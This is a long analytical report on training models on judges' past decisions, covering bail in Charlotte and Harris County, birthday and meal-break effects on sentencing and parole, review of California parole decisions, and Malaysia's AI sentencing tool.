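More data makes the model better at learning an artifact the judges share, because averaging over more decisions removes the judges' moods and makes their common response to a face easier to detect. With 100 defendants in each group, a 5.5-point gap in detention would be hard to distinguish from chance, since the standard error is about 6 points. With 2,400 in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points and the gap is clear.

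A model can even enlarge the effect. Suppose judges jail 28 percent of unkempt defendants and 22.5 percent of tidy ones with the same record. A program that jails everyone whose predicted chance of being jailed is above 25 percent would jail all of the unkempt defendants and none of the tidy ones. Consistently applying the judges' average tendency helped the predicted judge in New York, but here it would widen the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 100.

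Leaving out the photographs would prevent a model from learning about faces directly. But removing an input works only for influences that someone has thought to look for, and it is harder with language models, whose training text can carry demographic bias in many indirect ways.

### A gift on the defendant's birthday

Other shared influences make judges more lenient. Chen and Philippe (2023) examined about 4.3 million French convictions from 2003 to 2014 in *Clash of Norms*. French trials open with the judge stating the defendant's identity and date of birth, and courts schedule cases without regard to birthdays. On the defendant's birthday, judges were one percentage point less likely to impose any kind of prison sentence, including a suspended one. Sentences averaged 125 days and were roughly four days, or about 3 percent, shorter on birthdays. A separate estimate based on the logarithm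 of sentence length, which gives less weight to very long sentences, gave a reduction of about 6 percent. These estimates are imprecise, but there was no similar leniency on the day before or the day after. The reduction was clear only for defendants who were in court.

Chen and Philippe also studied some 600,000 American federal sentences from 1991 to 2003, when the guidelines were mandatory. Judges gave defendants sentenced on their birthdays the same number of months as others but added fewer extra days, 0.13 fewer on an average of 0.36. They did not remove the extra day from sentences of twelve months, where it helps the prisoner by making him eligible for time off for good behaviour. This suggests that they meant to be kind and weren't merely rounding down.

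Whether this is mercy depends on the judge's motive and on what counts as a ground for mercy. A judge who notices the birthday and spares the defendant a few days in prison may well act out of concern for him. But a birthday is unlike Tasioulas's grounds for mercy, such as grave misfortune or repentance, because it gives no reason to think that punishment would be harder on this defendant or less deserved. Someone tried a day later has just as strong a claim to kindness. The pattern is therefore better classed as an artifact, even if each judge's impulse was merciful. Chen and Philippe leave open whether society wants such leniency, but they warn that social rituals can lead to unfair decisions. They also found weak evidence that federal judges were more generous on birthdays to defendants of their own race, which would be even harder to defend.

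A model given only age and charge can't reproduce the four-day reduction for defendants tried on their birthdays. Birthday cases are about one in 365, so a model that predicts the mean would instead shorten every sentence by about fifteen minutes. A model given both the date of birth and the date of trial could in principle learn the rule and apply it without feeling any concern for the defendant.

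French judges showed part of their leniency in the charge, convicting defendants of slightly less serious offences on the defendants' birthdays. Once Chen and Philippe adjusted for this, the remaining reduction in sentences was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A model trained on the final charge would miss this leniency and treat the lighter sentence as routine, as it would when American lawyers had bargained over drug quantities.

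Officials may also react to birthdays in opposite ways. Moore and Pierce (2016), in *Reactance to Transgressors*, used scenario studies and more than 134,000 drunk-driving arrests to argue that authorities punish more harshly when an occasion such as a birthday leads people to expect leniency. If some officials are kinder and others harsher, a model trained on all their decisions could learn no birthday effect.

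### The disputed meal break

A pattern in decisions can also seem to come from the judge's mind when it comes from the way a court orders its cases. In the best-known example, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) recorded 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easy default of refusing.

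This reading holds only if the cases heard late were no weaker than those heard early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were no weaker, because judges chose their breaks without knowing which cases came next, and the order depended mostly on when lawyers arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their data, those prisoners succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. This ordering would produce part of the decline without any fatigue, but not all of it. If each group's success rate stayed constant, the overall rate would fall only from 35 to 15 percent, even in a session that began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones.

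Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that sensible time management could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took about 7 minutes, compared with 5 for refusals. Suppose a session lasts 12 minutes, half of all cases deserve parole, and the judge takes a break rather than start a case that won't fit. After a 7-minute grant, only a refusal fits in the remaining time. The first case in the session is a grant half the time, but the second is a grant only a third of the time. Grants that did not fit open the next session, raising its first-case rate to about 62 percent. This example needs no fatigue or hunger, but it does require the judge to guess how long the next case will take, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that judges knew nothing about that case.

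In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with new data from the same setting. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. In 804 parole rulings, the success rate fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent over a session, a much smaller drop than in the original study. Prisoners heard later in a session had lawyers less often, but eleven other characteristics were balanced, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for lawyers. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little support for them.

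They also found that prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point for each place in the order. They attribute this to the extra time in prison, but the same pattern would appear if prisoners heard later were riskier in ways the files don't record. A firmer test would need an order that nobody could influence. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, an electronic system assigned the loan applications and set their sequence.

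A model given each prisoner's place in the session would learn the decline whatever its cause. If the cause is that judges grow tired, a prisoner's place is an artifact, and engineers should remove it from the model's inputs. But if a prisoner's place partly reflects not having a lawyer, removing it would leave that disadvantage in the decisions, and a model that also had data on lawyers would go on applying it.

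## Houston bail: decisions that no simple model explains

Even with mug shots, the Charlotte models could not predict most of the variation in judges' decisions. The rest may have come partly from judges' moods and partly from their attention to a defendant's particular circumstances. How much of this remaining variation a model could learn depends partly on the kind of law the judges were applying.

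Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. As Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards*, lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, whereas a standard gets its content only when someone judges a case after people have acted. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules can be overinclusive, applying to people they should exempt, or underinclusive, missing people they should cover.

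Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, uses both a rule and a standard for people arrested for misdemeanours. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that most go free promptly under the rule, without a hearing. The others appear before a magistrate, who applies the standard and may demand money for their release only on "clear and convincing evidence" that they might flee or endanger the public.

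Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, similarly contrast two ideals of judging. Codified justice favours standard procedures over discretion, and the federal sentencing guidelines are one of their examples. Equitable justice relies on discretionary moral judgment in the individual case. They expect AI to move courts towards codified justice because it offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, they also consider whether engineers could code equity into the system.

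### Can past cases teach equity?

There is a serious argument that engineers could not train a model to make every exception that equity requires. Equity, in Aristotle's account, corrects a law in a case that the legislator did not foresee. A trained model generalises from past cases, and if a ground for an exception has never come up before, those cases contain no pattern for it. Engineers can add each new exception to the training data, but a rule with a thousand exceptions is still a general rule, and it will eventually fit some case badly for a reason that the exceptions don't cover.

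In his discussion of *epikeia* (published online by New Advent), Thomas Aquinas writes that someone who sets aside the letter of the law in one case is "passing judgment not on the law, but on some particular contingency". A judge can therefore make an exception for one defendant without changing the law. But a model trained on the judge's decisions will either fail to learn the exception or apply it, at least partly, to every defendant with the same recorded facts.

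A human judge can also respond to an unforeseen case the first time it arises, whereas a model must be retrained first. Crootof (2019) warns in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that translating rules into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence and makes it harder for the law to evolve.

But people write down many equitable exceptions. Blackhawk (2020), in *Equity Outside the Courts*, points out that legislatures and agencies create exceptions and pass narrowing amendments, and that for much of American history they did most of the country's equitable work. Human judges also learn from past cases, and when they meet a new kind of case, they rely on their understanding of what the rule is for. The argument does not show that a model could never acquire that understanding from material beyond court files.

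The argument is much stronger against a model whose only input is a fixed list of facts, because it can't respond to unrecorded facts. The Harris County study used models of this kind, then examined some of the hearing records to find what the models had missed.

### Contested cases before 21 magistrates

Before 2019, Harris County's magistrates had little discretion. A schedule started bail at $500 and raised it in $500 steps based on the charge and the defendant's record. Hearings typically took a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed the schedule. A class action over people jailed because they could not pay led to the O'Donnell consent decree, a settlement that a federal court enforces. *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the decree is still in force.

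Under the decree, six groups of people still need a hearing, including those accused of domestic violence, repeat drunk driving or a new offence while awaiting trial. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate sets either a secured bond, which requires money in advance, or a personal bond, which doesn't.

Manchanda and colleagues started with 64,803 such cases from 2020 to early 2025. In more than half, court staff had recommended release and the magistrate had agreed on paper. The researchers excluded these, along with cases that had missing data or involved people whom another authority was already holding. In the remaining 22,361 cases, magistrates refused a personal bond 82.5 percent of the time. This rate covers only the contested cases, and the county is much more lenient overall.

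### When every good tree is wrong

The study modelled each magistrate with decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. A small tree might begin with whether the defendant is 24 or younger. For younger defendants, the next question might be whether they have more than one earlier warrant, and for older ones, whether another charge is pending. Anyone can follow the questions to see why the tree predicts a refusal.

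Several trees often predict a magistrate's decisions about equally well. Statisticians call the group of models that perform nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Manchanda and colleagues used a program that finds every tree at most five questions deep that scores within 1 percent of the best. The sets ranged from 7 trees for one magistrate to 1,188 for another.

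A case counts as unexplainable if every tree in the magistrate's set predicts it wrongly. Suppose a magistrate's set contains three trees.

| Defendant | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Magistrate's decision | Unexplainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Refuse | Grant | Refuse | No |
| B | Refuse | Grant | Refuse | Grant | No |
| C | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Grant | Yes |

B's release fits Tree 2, which describes the magistrate's decisions as well as Tree 1 does. A researcher who had only Tree 1 would think the release was out of character. No tree in the set accounts for C's release.

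The trees in a set can also suggest different reasons for the same decisions. For one magistrate, a good tree used the defendant's age, while another omitted age and used whether the defendant had a medical condition. The data can't show whether this magistrate responds to youth or to illness.

A simple model can fail to explain a decision even when the data record the reason for it. To keep trees small, the program penalises each additional endpoint as heavily as half a percentage point of error. It also gives grants and refusals equal total weight, since otherwise a tree that always predicted refusal would look good. If a magistrate grants 175 bonds in 1,000 cases, those grants share half the weight, so each counts for about 0.29 percent of the total. If the magistrate granted one of them out of mercy, for a reason recorded in the data, adding a question that fits only that grant would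 reduce the error by 0.29 percentage points but add a penalty of 0.5 points. The best tree would therefore leave the question out.

### What the hearing records showed

About 18 percent of all cases were unexplainable, and the share ranged from 2 to 33 percent across magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of these cases and traced each to one of three causes. They do not report how many cases each cause accounted for.

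- Some records contained errors. In one case the data showed a personal bond, but the magistrate's comments argued against it. Someone had ticked more than one box on the form.
- Some magistrates knew about events outside Harris County, which the county's data did not cover. One defendant had missed court but told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. He got a personal bond.
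- Some magistrates mentioned particulars of the case that the data lacked. Two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and he got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and had also hit their three-month-old child, and he did not.

Manchanda and colleagues describe all three causes as noise. As this report uses the term, only the mistaken forms are close to noise, and even then the error is in the record of the decision rather than in the decision itself. The defendant's custody elsewhere and the severity of the assaults are unrecorded facts that give good reasons for treating people differently.

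The case of the man who had been in custody is a plain example of equity. Missing court normally counts against a defendant because it suggests that he may do so again, but it doesn't suggest that about someone who was locked up in another county. Aristotle's legislator would surely have made the same exception had he been present. The two assault cases show equity working in both directions, as Ransome said it could.

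Without a count for each cause, the sample gives only a loose estimate of how many decisions unrecorded facts explain. They would explain under 4 percent of all the decisions if 80 of the 100 had been mistaken forms, and about 16 percent if only 10 had been.

The way the researchers identified the causes also has a problem. Almost any hearing contains some detail that is missing from a spreadsheet, and a magistrate who refuses a bond out of irritation can still write down a respectable reason. Manchanda and colleagues do not describe reading the cases that the trees predicted correctly in the same way. If those records mention as many details missing from the spreadsheet, then finding such details in the unexplainable cases does not show that they caused the surprising decisions. A better test would mix both kinds of case and ask readers who had not seen the decisions to judge which hearings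 contained an unusual reason.

### How well small trees describe a magistrate

Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplainable cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. These trees matched between 75 and 100 percent of the decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers conclude that the magistrates generally behave like algorithms.

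The order of these steps matters. Suppose the best tree is wrong in 25 of a magistrate's 100 cases, and every other good tree is also wrong in the same 18 of those 25. Removing the 18 leaves 7 errors in 82 cases, so the tree's accuracy rises from 75 to 91 percent although the tree has not changed. In the study's figures, accuracy rises for each of these magistrates.

| Magistrate | Best small tree, all cases | New tree, unexplainable cases removed |
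|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 84% |
| 2 | 70% | 77% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 83% | 92% |

With all the cases included, only four of the 21 magistrates had a tree that matched 85 percent of their decisions. Part of the later improvement comes from a smaller penalty on large trees, but much of it must come from discarding the cases that the first trees got wrong.

The researchers remove these cases because a model may otherwise attribute the effect of a missing fact to a recorded one. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to find a magistrate's usual rule. It is less suitable for measuring how closely the magistrate follows that rule, because it excludes the decisions in which he departed from it.

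Age helped to predict the decisions of all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants helped for 19. For 12 of them, the fifteen most useful facts included whether the defendant was Black. Those magistrates may have responded to something correlated with race rather than to race itself. But the result does mean that a decision can fit a simple model well and still be unjust.

Some of the apparent leniency also had another explanation. Several trees predicted a personal bond for people whom the immigration authorities wanted to hold. The records suggested that magistrates granted these bonds because they expected those authorities to deal with the defendants. A model trained on these decisions could learn to recommend release for such people, and would seem lenient toward defendants who may never have left custody.

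### Each magistrate has a different rule

A tree fitted to one magistrate's decisions generally did not predict the others' decisions, whereas it would have if they had all followed similar rules. The trees for Magistrate 16 were wrong in about 6 percent of that magistrate's own cases, but much more often in the cases of Magistrates 1 and 8. Trees for Magistrates 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Those two magistrates did not decide the same cases, so the 94 percent measures disagreement between their trees.

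Manchanda and colleagues matched each case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and a similar one decided by a different magistrate. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

Both percentages are hard to interpret alone. Guessing produces 50 percent agreement only if the magistrates grant about half of the bonds. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time, because 0.825² + 0.175² is 0.71. The 76 percent is probably also too high, because the researchers had already removed the cases in which a magistrate broke his own pattern.

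The 21-point gap between the two figures is more informative because it suggests that much of the disagreement is level noise or pattern noise, which stays with a magistrate from case to case. However, some of the disagreement may come from differences in the cases each magistrate sees. New York's courts assigned defendants to judges roughly at random, but in Harris County a model could identify the magistrate from the facts of a case 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent by chance. Magistrates who see different kinds of defendant may also see different unrecorded facts.

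Occasion noise can't explain all of the 24 percent of similar cases that the same magistrate decided differently. The assault cases were similar in every recorded respect, yet the different decisions were justified. Telling whether mood or reasons caused a difference would again take repeated decisions on the same case, for which formal tests exist.

### Consistency and equity

Harris County's old bail schedule shows why consistency is a poor measure of justice. Before 2019, magistrates had the least room for equity and were at their most predictable. A model could have explained almost all of their decisions with little more than the charge and the criminal record. Yet Nguyen recounts that this system was found to worsen poverty without meaningfully promoting public safety.

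Unpredictable magistrates are not necessarily more equitable. The magistrate with 33 percent of cases unexplainable may listen more carefully than the others, or may be careless with forms. Judges who respond to unrecorded facts can also use them badly, as most of those in New York and in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have done. The Harris County study did not examine what defendants did after release, so it can't show which magistrates used such facts well.

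Equity may also appear in decisions that a simple model can explain. If a magistrate regularly goes easier on sick defendants, a tree may be able to represent the pattern, since the data recorded medical conditions. Mercy is harder to find, because none of the hearing records that the paper describes in detail mentions remorse or a dependant who needed care, though magistrates may just have had no reason to write these things down.

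### Would transcripts recover the missing reasons?

The most obvious remedy is to give the model transcripts of the hearings as well as the spreadsheet. The magistrate knew that a defendant had been in custody elsewhere because someone told him, and a transcript would include that explanation. Manchanda and colleagues suggest recording such details more consistently. One advantage of a transcript over extra columns is that nobody has to decide in advance which facts will matter. Every defendant at these hearings also has a lawyer to raise such facts, according to *On the U.S. District Court Decision*, a 2026 statement by the Harris County Public Defender's Office.

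The magistrates' written reasons would be a poorer source. The decree requires reasons for a secured bond but not for a personal bond, so a model trained on them would have reasons for all the severe decisions but only some of the lenient ones. The reasons can also reveal the decision. One form for a secured bond includes a finding that unaffordable bail is necessary, and a model could predict the decision from that sentence without learning why the magistrate made it. For the same reason, engineers would have to cut each transcript off before the ruling.

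Even then, the transcript would omit whatever the magistrate saw but nobody mentioned. It would also add new artifacts, as the mug shots did in Charlotte. For example, a defendant's grammar or the length of the lawyer's speech might predict the decision.

Researchers could test for this by editing transcripts. They could change the explanation given by the man who missed court because he was in custody, so that he says he overslept. A model that had learned the reason for the exception should become less likely to predict release. If they changed only his grammar, its prediction should stay the same. A harder test would use an excuse that appeared in none of the training hearings, such as a flood that closed every road to the courthouse. If the model treated the flood like custody, it would have extended the exception to a new kind of case.

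## Past decisions as a yardstick: parole in California and sentencing in Malaysia

The Harris County researchers set aside the decisions that their models could not explain. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, would instead send such decisions to other judges for review. Appeal courts can't rehear every case, so they charge filing fees to deter weak appeals, or have staff skim the files for cases worth a judge's time. Laqueur and Copus would add another screen, a model that predicts the decision in each case from the court's past decisions. The court would review the cases in which the actual decision was furthest from the prediction.

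### Many votes in every case

Laqueur and Copus call this method synthetic crowdsourcing. They imagine a court in which every judge votes many times in every case, at different times of day and after her football team has won or lost, and the majority prevails. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority would be right more often than a single judge if the judges are right more often than not. No real court could hold so many votes, but ordinary records contain similar cases that different judges decided under different conditions, and a model can use them to estimate how the vote would have gone.

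The method is a form of judgmental bootstrapping that uses flexible machine learning instead of a simple formula. The engineers withhold from the model any fact irrelevant to the merits of a case, such as the judge's name, the time of day or the outcome of the previous case. The prediction therefore averages over harsh and lenient judges, and over their good and bad moods.

In Laqueur and Copus's example, a court hears three types of case. Litigants win 90 percent of X cases and lose the rest only because they get a harsh judge or a judge in a harsh mood. They win 10 percent of Y cases, because they get a lenient judge or a judge in a lenient mood. Judges split evenly on Z cases. A decision's "degree of error" is the distance between its outcome, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the predicted chance of winning.

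| Type of case | Predicted chance of winning | Degree of error if the litigant wins | Degree of error if the litigant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A court that wanted to correct errors would start with the losses in X cases and the wins in Y cases. Z cases are more useful for clarifying the law, since they show where the court's judges disagree.

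Under this approach, a decision is an error if most judges would call it one. Laqueur and Copus define error this way because they think legal questions rarely have an objectively correct answer, and they want to help courts apply their own idea of justice. A mistake that most judges share therefore has a low degree of error. In a separate study of parole in New York, they estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. By that measure many of its refusals were needless, but a model of the board's decisions would have predicted most of them.

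Laqueur and Copus interpret the degree of error as the estimated percentage of judges who would disagree with a decision. This is correct only if the variation that the model can't predict is noise. In the earlier burglary example, if the records omit the sick child, every burglar's predicted chance of avoiding prison is 0.1, so sparing a carer has a degree of error of 0.9. Yet every judge in that court would have spared him. If one judge imprisoned a carer, the degree of error would be only 0.1, although all her colleagues would disagree.

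### Parole hearings in California

More than 35,000 prisoners in California are serving life sentences with the possibility of parole, according to Laqueur and Venancio in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*. A commissioner and a deputy question each candidate, typically for two to three hours, about his past, crime, conduct in prison and plans. The two officials deliberate in private, but the state makes transcripts of the hearings public. The transcripts give researchers much more information than most court data, which contain only a few recorded facts.

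Copus's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, uses a set of these hearings to demonstrate the potential of synthetic crowdsourcing. This can show that a model finds decisions that depart from the board's usual pattern. To learn whether those decisions were mistakes, reviewers would have to reconsider them without knowing which ones the model picked.

A group based mostly at Stanford assembled a larger collection of 35,105 transcripts from 2007 to 2018. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses for it. In the first, called reconnaissance, software extracts facts from each transcript, such as the conviction, the time served and the number of rehabilitation programmes completed, and statistical models show how commissioners weigh them. In the second, called reconsideration, software searches for individual decisions that seem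 inconsistent with the others. One technique takes a hearing's nearest neighbours, the cases most similar to it on chosen facts, and checks whether a few of them had a different outcome.

Bell and colleagues intend the list for auditors, review boards and lawyers, not for the commissioners who hold the hearings. Nearest neighbours are more useful in practice than a single score because a reviewer can read the comparison cases and decide whether they are alike. Reviewers of death sentences in some American states have made similar comparisons, but they relied on researchers to extract the facts from thousands of records by hand.

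In her Stanford thesis, Jenny Hong found that commissioners vary widely in how punitive they are, and that the assigned commissioner significantly affects the outcome. A model of the whole board averages out this level noise. Hong also found racial disparities in the quality of candidates' lawyers and in how much voice candidates have in the hearing. Both factors predict the outcome even after adjusting for the facts of the case. If a model's inputs include signs of poor representation, it will predict that badly represented prisoners lose, and the refusals they receive will not appear on the list. Engineers would have to recognise these inputs as artifacts and remove them, though they are less obviously artifacts than the time of day.

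### When mercy looks like a mistake

A merciful decision is often an outlier, so a screen for outliers will tend to flag it. Laqueur and Copus don't discuss mercy, but in their design the model only chooses cases for review, and a person who can read the whole file makes the decision. So a reviewer who learns why a commissioner released a prisoner can let the release stand.

Reviewers can protect mercy only as well as they recognise it. Suppose a parole board that may show mercy considers a hundred prisoners with similar, weak records. Ten are gravely ill, which the data do not show. Commissioners release five of the ill prisoners out of compassion and five healthy ones because they are in a generous mood. They refuse the other ninety, including five ill prisoners whose condition they overlooked. The model gives everyone a 0.1 chance of release, so each release has a degree of error of 0.9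 and each refusal 0.1. Reviewers accept illness as a reason for release four times in five, and cancel any release made without a reason.

| Which decisions reviewers examine | Ill prisoners released | Healthy prisoners released by luck | Ill prisoners still overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All surprising decisions | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Surprising refusals only | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Reviewing every surprising decision removes the lucky releases but also sends one ill prisoner back to his cell. The real loss could be larger, because a reviewer who sees a degree of error of 0.9 may expect a mistake, since Laqueur and Copus call a score of 0.95 "an indication that something has gone wrong". Commissioners may also stop granting unusual releases if they know that these lead to review.

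Reviewing only surprising refusals leaves every release in place. This preserves all the mercy that the commissioners showed, but it also preserves every lucky release, which matters if some of those prisoners are dangerous. It doesn't help the five ill prisoners the commissioners overlooked, because those refusals look routine on the recorded facts. If the data recorded illness and the board usually released ill prisoners, refusing one would be surprising, and reviewers could correct it. Reviewing refusals can therefore extend only the kinds of mercy that the board already shows regularly.

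Bell and colleagues report that in California the Governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of refusals, so a merciful grant comes under scrutiny with or without a model. A list of surprising refusals would help correct this imbalance, but the Governor could still reverse the board's merciful grants in murder cases.

However, the list would be short. In 2019 the board scheduled 6,061 hearings and granted parole 1,184 times. If the model's predictions are accurate on average, there should be about four grants to similar candidates for every refusal with a degree of error of 0.8, so 1,184 grants allow for at most about 300 such refusals. State law directs the board to "normally" grant parole, and to refuse it only when a candidate poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. If the board as a whole is stricter than the law requires, most of its unlawful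 refusals will match its usual practice, and a search for outliers will miss them. Reconnaissance is better suited to finding this kind of fault because it examines the board's overall pattern of decisions.

The legal test also gives commissioners little scope to show mercy for its own sake. They may consider a candidate's illness or repentance because it bears on the danger he poses, but they may not release him out of compassion if he remains an unreasonable risk. A merciful decision may therefore be a legal error, as in New York's bail courts.

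### Yesterday's norms

Crootof worries about legal lock-in, in which algorithms may preserve past norms that human judges would have abandoned. Laqueur and Copus answer that their model would change along with the judges. Judges would still make every initial decision without its guidance, so engineers could keep retraining it on recent decisions.

The answer is sound over the long run, but a change in norms still looks like a run of errors at first. Suppose commissioners used to grant parole in 10 percent of cases of a certain kind and now grant it in 50 percent. If engineers train the model on the last five years, with equal numbers of cases in each, its prediction after one year of the new practice is only 0.18. Each new grant then has a degree of error of 0.82 and goes near the top of the list. The prediction rises to 0.34 after three years and reaches 0.5 only after five. In the meantime,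 reviewers who prefer the old practice can use the list to find decisions to reverse. Reversals would not enter the training data directly, because Laqueur and Copus would train the model on the initial decisions. But commissioners who dislike being reversed might return to the old practice, and the change in norms would then disappear from the data.

A court that reviewed only surprising refusals would avoid this if norms became more lenient, because it wouldn't review the new grants. But if norms became harsher, the new refusals would seem surprising and the court would review them.

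### A recommendation before the sentence

Lock-in is a greater danger when judges see the model's answer before they decide. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have worked this way since February 2020. The judiciary and a state-owned firm, Sarawak Information Systems, built a tool that recommends sentences based on earlier ones. It initially covered drug possession and rape, and was trained on sentences from 2014 to 2019 in the courts' database.

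For drug possession, the magistrate enters facts such as the weight of the drug and the offender's age and job history. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) lists six inputs, some overlapping with these, that the tool treats as mitigating or aggravating: employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Few judges would defend treating a person more harshly because of his nationality or because a court had once acquitted him. Any link the tool learned between those two facts and the sentence would be an artifact. The developers removed race from the inputs, but nationality and occupation may carry some of the same information.

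The inputs can also be too coarse. In rape cases, one input is whether the victim suffered psychological distress, answered only yes or no. Sanghvi and colleagues object that distress comes in degrees. A judge who gave longer sentences for more severe distress would have followed a principle, but the tool could learn only the average sentence for everyone in the "yes" group.

### The first two sentences

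Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun first used the tool on 19 February 2020 in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reports that she sentenced two men who had pleaded guilty to possessing methamphetamine. Christopher Divineson Moinol had 0.16 grams. The tool recommended nine months in prison, and he received nine months. Denis Modili had 0.01 grams. The tool recommended ten months, possibly because he was already serving eight months for taking drugs, and Kakayun gave him twelve.

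She gave the high rate of drug cases in the area as one reason for a longer sentence. This is a general argument for deterrence, unrelated to Modili in particular. It may also have been counted twice. The tool had learned from sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, and if earlier magistrates had punished people more heavily because drugs were common there, the ten months already included that increase.

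Daud (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System*, reports that the ten months came with a calculated probability of 54.31 percent. Daud explains that the tool compares a fine with imprisonment and expresses its recommendation as a percentage, so the figure may mean that 54 percent of comparable offenders went to prison and 46 percent paid a fine. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, infer how the tool might work from details in the judgment. They discuss two standard methods that would fit this reading. Logistic regression could estimate the chance of prison, and linear regression could estimate the number of months.

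If that reading is right, Modili's case was close to a Z case. Laqueur and Copus's method would assign a degree of error of 0.46 to a prison sentence and 0.54 to a fine, so neither would stand out. A tool that recommends the likelier option would recommend prison, even though the split is nearly even.

Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, had objected before sentencing. He argued that the court should consider only material presented to it, and that the recommendation might influence the magistrate even though she was free to ignore it. He relied on two articles of the Federal Constitution, one allowing the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with law and the other guaranteeing equality before the law. David Wong, then the chief judge for the two states, replied that the tool would make sentences more consistent. He also pointed out that the accused could confirm or withdraw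 a guilty plea after hearing the likely sentence, which benefits defendants.

On appeal, the High Court reduced Modili's sentence to six months. It gave no reasons and did not address the constitutional question. The six months may reflect the tiny amount of the drug, sympathy for Modili or a general dislike of long sentences for possession.

### How often magistrates departed from it

*As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports on a 2020 assessment of the pilot by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank. The institute found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases. Some went lower because of mitigating factors, which is consistent with equity or mercy. Others went higher because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent. The institute considered five years of data somewhat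 limited compared with the databases that developers elsewhere use. It welcomed the removal of race but said that such measures did not make the system perfect.

That rate suggests the tool had not replaced the judges' discretion, but Hamid Ismail fears it gradually will. He told Chandran that it "acts like a senior judge", whose view young magistrates may accept without question.

How quickly sentences can change depends heavily on how often magistrates follow the tool. Suppose it recommends ten months for some offence, but magistrates who decide without it have come to favour six. Engineers periodically retrain the tool on the latest sentences, and it then recommends the average of those sentences. If magistrates follow it in a third of cases, the next recommendation is a third of ten plus two-thirds of six, or 7.3 months.

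| Share of cases in which magistrates follow the tool | After one retraining | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7.3 months | 6.4 months | 6.0 months |
| Nine tenths | 9.6 months | 9.2 months | 7.4 months |
| All | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |

At the rate the institute found, retraining would keep the tool close to current opinion. If the rate were nine tenths, most magistrates would still be giving sentences of more than seven months after ten rounds of retraining. Without retraining, the tool would keep recommending ten months, however often magistrates departed from that.

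### From Borneo to the peninsula

In July 2021 the federal judiciary began introducing the tool in Peninsular Malaysia, starting with twenty offences in Kuala Lumpur and nearby Shah Alam. Its recommendations there were based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, according to the University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), so any harshness or leniency shared by courts in those states would have carried over to the peninsula. In one Kuala Lumpur case that year, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for a man who had voluntarily hurt someone, and the magistrate imposed 1,800. One case can't show whether sentences in the capital were generally higher or whether this offender deserved more than most.

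Appeal courts have not treated the tool's recommendation as a separate legal question. In 2025 a man in Sandakan, Sabah, appealed against a ten-month prison sentence for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, arguing that the sentence recommended by the tool was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had considered everything relevant. On this approach, a sentence that follows the tool's recommendation will stand on appeal as long as the magistrate can give ordinary reasons for it.

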